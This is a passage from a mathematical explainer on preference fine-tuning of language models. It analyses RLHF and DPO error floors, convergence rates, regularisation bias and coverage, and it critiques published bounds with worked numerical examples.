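# Convergence and error floors of RLHF and DPO under approximate optimisation

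## How preference fine-tuning works and where its error comes from

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. By then the model writes fluent text, but it often answers in ways its developers do not want. It is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but a judge can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons from people, or from another AI model, and train the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

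In theory, RLHF and DPO share the same exact solution. In practice, training does not reach it because it stops after finitely many steps, learns from a limited set of comparisons and follows noisy gradients. More training would reduce the resulting error, but no amount would eliminate it.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single choice instead of a sequence of words. The model at the start of preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. To build a dataset of n comparisons, developers draw two responses to each prompt, often from π_ref, and a judge marks a winner y_w and a loser y_l.

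The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these judgements to a hidden "true" reward r*(x, y):

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, adding the same number to every reward for a prompt does not change them, and we cannot tell from comparisons whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

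A reward model gives each response a single number, which is a crude summary of what a judge values. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a judge of two answers to a medical question prefers the cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much weight the judge gave to caution relative to brevity, so the reward model has to learn this from many other comparisons. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

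### The regularised objective and its exact solution

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and is zero only when the two policies agree. The regularisation strength β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

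If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, the maximiser has a closed form:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. Zhao proves this with a Lagrange multiplier, but substitution is quicker. Solving the formula for π_ref and inserting the result into the objective gives, for a single prompt,

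J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π and the KL divergence is never negative, so π_β is the unique best choice. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference.

DPO comes from reading the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

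r(x, y) = β · log(π_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the awkward part, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. Replacing π_β by the policy in training leaves the DPO loss, the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

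The implicit reward is β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Each gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, with a weight that is largest where the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal value in the ideal case, which *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as unlimited comparisons, exact optimisation, a reward model that can represent r* and a policy model that can represent π_β.

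### Reward given up to the penalty

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of how far a trained policy falls short. The reward gap is the expected true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the trained policy. The regularised gap is the same shortfall measured on J, the reward minus the KL penalty. By the identity above, it equals β · KL(π ‖ π_β) when J uses the true reward. The regularised gap is then zero at the ideal policy π_β, but the reward gap generally is not.

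In a simple example, one prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. By the closed form, the regularised optimum picks the better response with probability e^(1/β)/(e^(1/β) + 1) = σ(1/β), so its expected reward is also σ(1/β). The best possible policy always picks that response and has an expected reward of 1. The difference, 1 − σ(1/β), is the regularisation bias.

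Nika and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the difference between the two gaps. At the regularised optimum, the bound is β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π_β ‖ π_ref), where π_opt is the policy with the highest true reward. In the example, KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) is ln 2, so dropping the subtracted term gives the simpler bound β · ln 2.

| β | Probability of the better response | Reward lost | Bound with both KL terms | Simple bound β · ln 2 |
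|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, the simple bound is about 1,500 times the true loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to β, while the true loss in this example shrinks roughly like e^(−1/β). A term proportional to β in a theorem is therefore an upper bound, and may be far larger than the loss the penalty causes.

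The reference policy matters as much as β. If it picks the better response once in a thousand tries, the regularised optimum still picks that response 96% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the optimum picks it just 0.7% of the time and loses almost all the available reward.

The two gaps can also shrink at different speeds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) separates learning which response is best from learning the whole distribution π_β. In offline RLHF, the expected reward lost by always giving the top-scoring response falls exponentially if the best response leads the others by a clear margin and some further conditions hold. The regularised policy's probabilities for responses that nobody would select may still be changing at that point. A method whose regularised gap shrinks slowly may therefore still find good answers quickly.

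### Four sources of error

The total reward gap splits into four parts along a chain of policies. The chain starts at π_opt and passes to π_β, the regularised optimum for the true reward. Next comes π_∞, the policy that a method would return with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, given the models it has. Then comes π_n, the exact solution for the n comparisons at hand, and last π_t, the policy after t training steps. With V(π) for the expected true reward,

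reward gap of π_t = [V(π_opt) − V(π_β)] + [V(π_β) − V(π_∞)] + [V(π_∞) − V(π_n)] + [V(π_n) − V(π_t)].

The brackets are, in order, the regularisation bias, the class error, the statistical error and the optimisation error. More steps affect only the optimisation error, and more comparisons affect the statistical error. Reducing the class error requires a more expressive model, and reducing the regularisation bias requires a smaller β or a better reference policy. The regularisation bias cannot be negative, but the other three terms can. For example, when the loss is built on few comparisons, a policy stopped early can earn more true reward than the exact solution, which makes its optimisation error negative. The split assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Systematically wrong labels shift the target itself, and collecting more of them does not correct the shift.

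Class error is easiest to see in a log-linear policy, which many of the theorems assume. Such a policy represents each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features ψ(x, y), and sets π(y | x) proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ holds the trainable parameters. If the two responses in the example above had identical features, every θ would give them equal probability. The policy would stay at 50/50 and lose half the available reward, regardless of the data, the training time or β.

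The literature uses "bias", sometimes in the form "policy bias", for two of these four errors. Below, "regularisation bias" always means the error a KL penalty causes on the original objective, and "class error" means the error due to the limits of the policy model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, use "regularization bias" in the same sense. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use "parameterization bias" for a class error. Reinforcement-learning theory often has a term ε_bias, which *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) describes as the discrepancy between the chosen policy class and the set of all policies. Standard bounds contain an error floor proportional to √ε_bias. *Beyond State-Wise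 Mirror Descent* (2026) has a similar "intrinsic bias" and proves that it vanishes when the policy has a free parameter for every prompt–response pair, and when a log-linear policy shares its features with a linear value model. Neither result removes regularisation bias.

### How fast training converges

Two speeds of convergence recur in the theorems. Under linear convergence, also called geometric, each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor below one. With a factor of 0.9, reducing the error from 1 to one in a million takes 132 steps. Under quadratic convergence, once the error is already small, each step roughly squares it. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001, so it falls below one in a million in three steps.

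Whether gradient descent converges linearly depends on the shape of the loss f. Smoothness means that the gradient changes between two parameter settings by at most L times the distance between them. A gradient step of size 1/L then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards in every direction at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ, so it has a single lowest point.

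The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition asks for less. It requires ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), where f* is the lowest value of the loss, so that the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Putting this into the guarantee from smoothness gives

f(next step) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L) · (f(this step) − f*).

This is linear convergence, and the argument does not require the loss to be convex. If L is 100 times μ, each step removes at least 1% of the remaining error. Polyak proposed the condition in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity and applied it to several problems, including logistic regression.

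Preference losses need the weaker PL condition because they have flat directions. If a reward model has one free number for each of two responses, adding 5 to both numbers leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore has many lowest points, which is possible under the PL condition but not under strong convexity. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss as a function of the reward difference also shrinks as the two rewards move apart, from 0.25 at a difference of 0 to about 0.007 at a difference of 5. Many theorems therefore confine the parameters to a ball of fixed size, which keeps this curvature from approaching zero.

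The guarantee can be quite local. Wu and colleagues study a DPO-like objective whose responses come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. They prove strong concavity, the equivalent of strong convexity for maximisation, only within about 0.174/β of the starting parameters. Adding a separately weighted KL penalty extends this to a larger bounded region. With noisy gradients, their error bound has one term that shrinks geometrically and a noise floor that depends on the step size and falls as the batch of samples grows. So with a fixed step size, even the optimisation error need not go to zero. However, with the constants as stated, the geometric term shrinks only if L/μ is below about 1.6. They assume a small L because the value they can derive is too large to give a useful rate.

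### From a small loss to a good policy

Convergence theorems usually bound the training loss, while users care about the policy. Strong convexity connects the two. If θ* is the minimiser, then

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≥ (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖².

Suppose training stops with the loss within ε of its minimum. The right-hand side is then at most ε, and rearranging gives ‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ). The loss changes little near its minimum, so a tiny excess loss can correspond to a much larger error in the parameters. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the parameters may be off by up to about 0.014. Making this bound ten times smaller requires an ε a hundred times smaller. Under the PL condition, the same bound holds for the distance to the nearest minimiser.

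The same tolerance allows a larger error when curvature is low, reaching 0.14 at μ = 0.01. In DPO with a log-linear policy, the curvature contains a factor β², so halving β roughly doubles the parameter error at a given tolerance, other things being equal. A smaller β therefore reduces regularisation bias but requires a more exact solution to keep the parameter error from growing.

The effect of a parameter error depends on which gap one measures. In the two-response example with β = 1, moving the probability of the better response from 0.73 down to 0.72 lowers the reward by 0.01 but the regularised objective by only about 0.00025, because that objective is flat at its peak. A policy can therefore be almost optimal on the regularised objective and still get noticeably less reward than the policy that maximises it.

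### Coverage

A small average error on the data helps little if the policy produces responses that the data rarely contain. Coverage describes how well the sampling policy represents the responses that the target policy is likely to produce. For data drawn from the reference policy, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. A small ratio means good coverage.

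Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the target policy gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The largest ratio of target to reference probability is 90, for the third response. If a reward model is exactly right about the first two responses and wrong by 1 about the third, its average squared error is 0.01 on the reference policy's responses and 0.90 on the target policy's, which is 90 times as much.

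If the third response never appears in the data, the ratio has no upper limit, and Song and colleagues prove that DPO can then fail completely. In their construction, the implicit rewards of the two sampled responses are too low by the same small amount. The difference between them is still correct, so the error does not increase the DPO loss. But probabilities must sum to one, so the missing probability goes to the third response. An error of 0.1 gives it 10% of the probability at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. RLHF avoids this as long as its reward model gives bounded scores, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. It needs good coverage only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference.

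Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the infinite case is an idealisation, but the drift can be measured. Song and colleagues trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts, once with DPO and once with a variant that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. The penalty cut the KL divergence from 45 to 27 in the smaller model and from 69 to 49 in the larger. With GPT-4 as judge, the variant also had higher win rates, at 46% compared with 42% for DPO in the smaller model and 50% compared with 44% in the larger. These results fit the coverage argument, but ordinary overfitting could also explain them, because the same penalty reduced overfitting when training ran for five passes over the data.

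## Gradient descent on a fixed dataset with linear models

RLHF and DPO are easiest to compare when both reduce to logistic regression on a fixed set of comparisons. For this case, Nika and colleagues (2024) bounded the reward gap of each method, first with exact solvers and then with gradient methods that stop after t steps. Their bounds are a useful starting point because they have separate terms for the KL penalty, the data and the unfinished optimisation. However, several steps in the proofs do not hold as written, and later work has revised the comparison between the two methods.

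### Models and algorithms

Prompts and responses come from finite sets, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear, r*(x, y) = ω* · φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of d_R features of a response and ω* contains their unknown weights. The policy is log-linear, with d_P features ψ and parameters θ. All feature vectors have length at most 1, ω has length at most F, and θ has length at most B. The losses depend on the comparisons only through the feature differences Δφ = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) and Δψ = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

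Nika and colleagues also assume that the reference policy is log-linear, with parameters θ_ref, and that the policy features can express every reward the reward features can. The regularised optimum π_β is then log-linear too, so there is no class error. (They treat rewards that no linear model can represent separately.)

RLHF fits its reward model by projected gradient descent. Each step moves ω against the gradient of the logistic loss and, if the result is longer than F, shrinks it back to length F:

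ω_{t+1} = proj_F(ω_t − η · ∇L(ω_t)), with η = e^(−2F).

DPO applies the same procedure to θ, with the limit B and a step size of order 1/β².

The policy stage of RLHF climbs the regularised objective J, with the learned reward in place of the true one:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η′ · (ΨΨᵀ)† · ∇J(θ_t), with η′ at most n/β.

The matrix Ψ has one column of features for every possible response to every prompt in the dataset, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. Multiplying by (ΨΨᵀ)† corrects for features that overlap or differ in scale. The update resembles the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Unlike this update, the natural policy gradient weights the features by the policy's current probabilities.

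All three algorithms compute exact gradients from the whole dataset, so the rates below do not cover the noisy gradients of ordinary language-model training.

### The three convergence rates

For the reward model, the proof follows the route described in the previous section, from the PL condition to a small excess loss and from there to a small error in ω. The PL constant here is proportional to 1/n, which gives

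mean of ((ω_t − ω_n) · Δφ)² ≤ O((1 − 1/n)^t).

Here ω_n is the exact solution for the n comparisons. The left-hand side is the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over the dataset.

The DPO loss for a log-linear policy is the mean of −log σ(β(θ − θ_ref) · Δψ). It has the same form as the reward model's loss, except that its gradient contains a factor β and its curvature a factor β². The same argument leads Nika and colleagues to

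mean of ((θ_t − θ_n) · Δψ)² ≤ O((1/β)(1 − β/n)^t).

The proof for the RLHF policy tracks the logits θ · ψ(x, y), the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. At the optimum, the logits equal log π_ref plus the learned reward over β, up to a constant for each prompt. At the largest allowed step size, each update multiplies the distance to these optimal logits by at most 1 − p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability the current policy gives any response. Throughout training, p_min provably stays above a positive constant, so the distance shrinks geometrically. A small error in the logits means a small KL divergence from the optimum, and the regularised gap on the learned reward is at most O(e^(−t)/β).

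### What remains after training

More steps bring each method closer to the exact solution for its dataset, but that solution has a statistical error. For RLHF, let r̂ be the learned reward, Ĵ the regularised objective with r̂ in place of r*, and π̂ the policy that maximises Ĵ. Then

J(π_β) − J(π̂) = [J(π_β) − Ĵ(π_β)] + [Ĵ(π_β) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. In the other two brackets the KL penalties cancel, leaving only differences between r* and r̂. The regularised gap is therefore at most twice the largest reward error, whatever the value of β. Nika and colleagues combine this argument with a result of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) on the error of a linear reward model, and get a term of order √(d_R/n).

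The analysis of DPO starts from the policy's parameters θ. The regularised gap equals β times the KL divergence from π_β, and for log-linear policies this divergence is at most of the order of the squared error in θ. DPO estimates βθ by logistic regression, with a squared error of order d_P/n. The squared error in θ is then of order d_P/(β²n), and multiplying by β shows that the regularised gap is at most of order d_P/(βn).

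Leaving out constants and logarithms, the full bounds on the reward gap are

RLHF: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β

DPO: β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn) + (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t.

The terms containing t vanish as training continues. The error floor consists of the first term, which bounds the regularisation bias, and the second, which is the statistical error.

With exact optimisation, β can go to 0 in RLHF, which removes the regularisation term and leaves the statistical term unchanged. With finitely many steps, β cannot go to 0 because the term e^(−t)/β would diverge. In DPO, even with exact optimisation, a smaller β reduces the term βK but increases the term d_P/(βn), where K is KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref). Their sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/(nK)), where the two terms are equal. If K is a constant, the best β and DPO's error floor are both of order √(d_P/n), so the floor depends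 on n in the same way as RLHF's.

### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 10,000 comparisons and 100 features in each model, and set K and all hidden constants to one.

| β | Regularisation term | RLHF statistical term | DPO statistical term | Steps to halve DPO's optimisation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 693,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 139,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 69,000 |
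| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 13,900 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6,900 |

At β = 0.1, both statistical terms are 0.1 and both error floors are 0.2. The reward model's optimisation term halves every 6,900 steps at any β, while DPO's takes 69,000 steps to halve at β = 0.1. Reducing these terms to 0.01 takes about 46,000 steps for the reward model and about 691,000 for DPO.

The reward model's numbers should be twice as large because the convergence theorem bounds the squared reward error, while RLHF's gap grows with the reward error itself. Taking the square root doubles the halving time to about 13,900 steps.

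All these numbers come from worst-case upper bounds on training time, so they do not predict how long a real run takes. The bounds can be very loose. For example, copying every comparison ten times leaves the average loss and its gradient unchanged, so gradient descent takes exactly the same steps. But it makes n, and therefore the bound on the number of steps, ten times as large.

The factor 1/n comes from a mistake in the proof. The gradient is an average of n vectors, one per comparison, and Nika and colleagues bound its squared length from below by adding up the squared lengths of the separate vectors. But the vectors can cancel. Two judges who disagree about the same pair of responses, for example, give vectors that cancel exactly at ω = 0. The resulting lower bound stays above zero throughout the allowed region, which is impossible if the loss has a minimum inside the region, because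 the gradient is zero at such a minimum.

Gradient descent still converges linearly. Within a bounded range, the logistic loss is a strongly convex function of the reward differences, which are linear in ω, and Karimi and colleagues showed that a strongly convex function composed with a linear map satisfies the PL condition. As long as the projection never takes effect, the rate depends on how evenly the feature differences cover the different directions, with no separate dependence on the number of comparisons. If the coverage is perfectly even and reward differences stay below 1, a well-chosen step removes at least 79% of the excess loss. If the data vary 10,000 times less in one direction than in another, halving the excess loss can take up to about 8,800 steps.

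### Why the two statistical terms do not separate the methods

The bounds do not imply either of the conclusions that Nika and colleagues suggest. Because 1/n shrinks faster than 1/√n, they suggest that DPO does better once n is much larger than the number of features. They also suggest that RLHF does better when n is smaller than the number of features, which they say is usual for language models.

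Suppose both methods use the same features, and write v = β(θ − θ_ref). DPO's implicit reward is then v · φ(x, y) plus a constant for each prompt, and its loss is the mean of −log σ(v · Δφ). This is exactly the reward model's loss. If the limits F and B play no role, RLHF and DPO therefore find the same weights v = ω, and with exact optimisation both return the policy proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(ω · φ(x, y)/β).

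Because both methods produce the same policy, both bounds apply to each method, up to constants. The smaller bound is more informative. It is √(d/n) when β is below √(d/n), and d/(βn) when β is above it. The bounds differ because of how they are proved, with the first using the size of the reward error and the second using its square divided by β. Shi and colleagues also note that the two methods need the same number of samples in this kind of linear model.

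The claim about small datasets compares two uninformative bounds. With 10,000 comparisons, a million features and β = 0.1, the RLHF term is 10 and the DPO term is 1,000, but the reward gap cannot exceed 1 because the true reward lies between 0 and 1.

Nika and colleagues present √(d_R/n) as both an upper and a lower bound for RLHF. Their lower bound uses a construction from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao in which the reference policy is already optimal. But RLHF is given the reference policy, and a learner that kept it would have no reward gap in this construction. The lower bound therefore does not carry over to methods that start from the reference policy and penalise departures from it.

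The methods could still differ if a few features determine the reward but the policy needs many, because RLHF's bound then contains the small number d_R and DPO's the large number d_P. The paper predicts a greater difference in tasks with a sequence of decisions, and it extends its exact-solver bounds to such tasks when each action has a predictable result. For single responses, though, the difference depends partly on how the policy is parameterised. The reference probabilities are already known, so DPO can train a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(θ · φ), which has only d_R parameters.

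### Whether a small β slows DPO down

The bound that Nika and colleagues derive implies that setting β to its best order, 1/√n, slows DPO's convergence, although they state that this choice does not affect the rate. The factor 1 − β/n becomes 1 − 1/n^1.5, so the halving time grows from about 0.69 · n steps to about 0.69 · n^1.5. For 10,000 comparisons, this is an increase from 6,900 steps to 693,000, and for a million comparisons, from 693,000 to 693 million.

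Here the statement is right, but the bound is wrong. A gradient step of size η on θ changes v by ηβ² times the gradient with respect to v. The theorem makes η proportional to 1/β², so β cancels, and v follows the same path from the reference policy for every β. With shared features, the reward model also follows this path. The error in the bound comes from the appendix, where the lower bound on the squared gradient contains β² but the PL constant derived from it contains only β. Correcting the PL constant to contain β² cancels the β² in the smoothness constant, and the factor becomes 1 − c/n, where c does not shrink with β. In the worked example, this correction reduces DPO's halving time at β = 0.1 from 69,000 steps to 6,900.

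A smaller β still makes the policy more sensitive to errors in v, because the policy depends on v/β. The prefactor 1/β in the bound reflects this. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the prefactor by ten, which takes about 23,000 extra steps to offset at a halving time of 6,900. The step size matters more, because if it stays fixed while β falls from 1 to 0.1, each step moves v only a hundredth as far.

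In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite, that a smaller β makes DPO converge faster. They study noisy gradient steps on a softmax policy and bound the smallest squared gradient during training. One term of the bound comes from the noise and is proportional to β², while the other depends on the initial excess loss and has no explicit factor of β. But the gradient with respect to θ is β times the gradient with respect to v, so the same error in the implicit reward gives a squared gradient 100 times smaller at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. A small gradient with respect to θ therefore does not show that the policy is close to its optimum.

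### The assumptions behind the RLHF policy stage

The rate e^(−t)/β requires Ψ to have full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Ψ has d_P rows and one column for every response to every prompt, so d_P must be at least the number of prompts times the number of possible responses. With 10,000 prompts and two possible responses to each, the model needs at least 20,000 features. The worked example has 100, so the theorem does not cover it. Nika and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive because one can always construct richer features, but using 20,000 features raises DPO's statistical term at β = 0.1 from 0.1 to 20. A language model can produce so many responses that no practical number of features would satisfy the assumption.

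The hidden constant is an even bigger problem. In the appendix, the exponential factor is e^(−C(t−1)), with

C = (1/Y) · exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y),

where Y is the number of possible responses. For two responses and B = 1, this bound halves every 309,000 steps at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it takes about 3 × 10³¹ steps.

The algorithm does much better than this bound, but it can be slow. In the earlier two-response example at β = 0.1, the regularised optimum picks the better response 99.995% of the time. With the largest allowed step size, the policy reaches 99.3% in one step and then loses less than 0.01 of reward. Progress then slows because each step is proportional to the probability of the worse response, which is now small. The next step closes 1.3% of the remaining distance in log-odds, and near the optimum each step closes about 0.009%. The true natural gradient corrects for the small probability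 and, with a step size of 1/β, reaches the optimum in one step.

### Bounded parameters, split data and constants

The analysis limits θ to a fixed maximum length B, but with shared features the optimum is θ_ref + ω*/β, which moves further from θ_ref as β falls. If ω* has length 1, the optimum is at a distance of 10 from θ_ref when β = 0.1 and 100 when β = 0.01. Letting β shrink as the dataset size n grows therefore requires B to grow like 1/β. This has little effect on DPO's upper bound, because its constants depend mainly on the product βB. But the proof of the matching lower bound requires every response to have some minimum probability, and this minimum falls exponentially as B grows. The proof therefore does not establish d_P/(βn) as a lower bound when β shrinks with n.

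RLHF's guarantee also assumes that the two stages use independent data. Nika and colleagues suggest splitting the dataset in half, which does not change the order of the bound. In the worked example, the split raises RLHF's statistical term from 0.1 to 0.14, while DPO can use all 10,000 comparisons. Developers can avoid this increase because the policy stage needs only prompts, and fresh, unlabelled prompts are easy to collect.

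Setting all constants to one also hides how slowly the bound on the excess loss can shrink. If F = 1 (the smallest limit that allows a reward of 1) and feature differences have length 1, the reward model's factor in the appendix is about 1 − 0.00015/n. Halving the bound then takes 47 million steps instead of 6,900.

The statistical term for RLHF has two such constants. One grows with the reward difference between two responses, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome carries little information. The other measures coverage, and is large if the data vary little in some feature direction. With 100 features and F = 1, the bound stays above 1 until there are about 227,000 comparisons, even if coverage is perfectly uniform.

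*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with explicit constants and removes an additive term from the earlier bound that need not shrink as the dataset grows. Its main advance concerns nonlinear reward models, and for linear ones the error is still of order √(d_R/n). In the worked example with F = 1, the formula bounds the typical error in a predicted reward difference by 1.15 with 95% confidence. This gives little information, because the true differences lie between −1 and 1. Under standard large-sample theory for logistic regression, the actual error is 0.20 to 0.23, about a fifth of the bound.

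### Evidence from a language model

Nika and colleagues ran no experiments and call for large-scale tests of their theory. Shi and colleagues provide a small test of the statistical part. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters in two ways, as a reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They used two sets of labels, one recording which response was better overall and the other which was safer. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both sets.

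In the linear model with shared features, the reward model and DPO's implicit reward would have been equally accurate. In a language model they have different forms even when they share an architecture. The reward model computes one score from the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward sums log-probability ratios over the response's tokens. The experiment supports RLHF's advantage on small datasets, but for a reason the 2024 bounds do not include. It varied only the amount of data, so it does not test the convergence rates.

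## Policy optimisation with imperfect value estimates

The second stage of RLHF optimises the policy against a fixed reward model and fits no comparisons, so its errors come from the optimiser, the estimates that guide it, and the limits of the policy model. The theory is clearest for the natural policy gradient, which converges linearly to the regularised optimum π_β when the values are exact. If the values have bounded errors, it converges at the same rate, but only to a neighbourhood of π_β.

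### The update and its rate

Suppose the policy has one free logit for each response to a prompt. Plain policy gradient moves the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − average],

where the average is the policy's mean of the two terms before it. The factor π(y) means that a rare response hardly moves, however good it is. The natural policy gradient removes this factor. With step size η, the update becomes

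π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)]^(ηβ).

The square bracket is proportional to π_β, so each new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the old policy and the regularised optimum.

The rate follows in one line. Let u_t be the log-odds of one response against another under π_t, and u* the same log-odds under π_β. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

u_{t+1} − u* = (1 − ηβ) · (u_t − u*).

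In the earlier two-response example at β = 0.1, the log-odds start at 0 and the target is 10. With ηβ = 0.1, the log-odds reach 6.5 after ten steps, and the policy picks the better response 99.85% of the time. With ηβ = 1, the policy converges in one step, as mentioned earlier. The number of responses and their probabilities do not affect the convergence rate, whereas the bound by Nika and colleagues depends on the smallest probability.

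Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, proved this result and extended it to sequences of decisions. Their objective has a bonus for entropy (randomness) in place of the KL penalty, but adding β · log π_ref(y) to the reward turns it into the KL-penalised objective. They also caution that the method converges to the regularised optimum, so fast convergence does not reduce regularisation bias.

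### Where the floor comes from

Now suppose that step t uses a value r(y) + e_t(y) instead of r(y), with an error of at most δ for every response. The difference between two such errors is at most 2δ, so

|u_{t+1} − u*| ≤ (1 − ηβ) · |u_t − u*| + 2ηδ.

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives

|u_t − u*| ≤ (1 − ηβ)^t · |u_0 − u*| + 2ηδ · [1 + (1 − ηβ) + (1 − ηβ)² + …].

The first term is the initial error, which decays geometrically. The bracket collects the errors from all the steps so far, with older errors counting for less. It never exceeds 1/(ηβ), so the second term never exceeds 2δ/β, which is the error floor. The step size cancels because a smaller step adds less error each time but also makes old errors decay more slowly.

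Optimisation reaches the floor when the errors are the same at every step, for example when a value model is consistently wrong about some response. Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel, and in that case the step size does matter. The table compares the two cases for errors of the same typical size.

| ηβ | Steps to halve the initial error | Floor from independent noise, relative to a constant error |
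|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 7% |

Smaller steps or larger batches lower the part of the error floor that comes from sampling noise, but they do not reduce persistent error. Reducing that requires a better value estimate or a more expressive model.

A log-odds error of 2δ/β sounds large when β is small, but its effect on the regularised gap is milder. The gap equals β · KL(π ‖ π_β), and a constant error of at most δ makes this KL divergence at most (δ/β)²/2. The gap is then at most δ²/(2β). Take two equally good responses, β = 0.1, and value errors of +0.05 and −0.05. The policy settles at 73% for the first response instead of 50%, and its regularised gap is 0.011, close to the bound of 0.0125. A general version of the guarantee by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, gives 0.2 for the same case, because it is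 linear in δ. (They use it as one component of training with safety constraints.)

If the whole response is treated as one choice and scored by the reward model, the value of a sampled response is that score, and δ would be zero. In practice, training uses only a few responses to each prompt and has to generalise to the rest. Many methods also treat each token as a separate choice, so a second network must predict the final score from an unfinished response.

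### Errors compound across tokens

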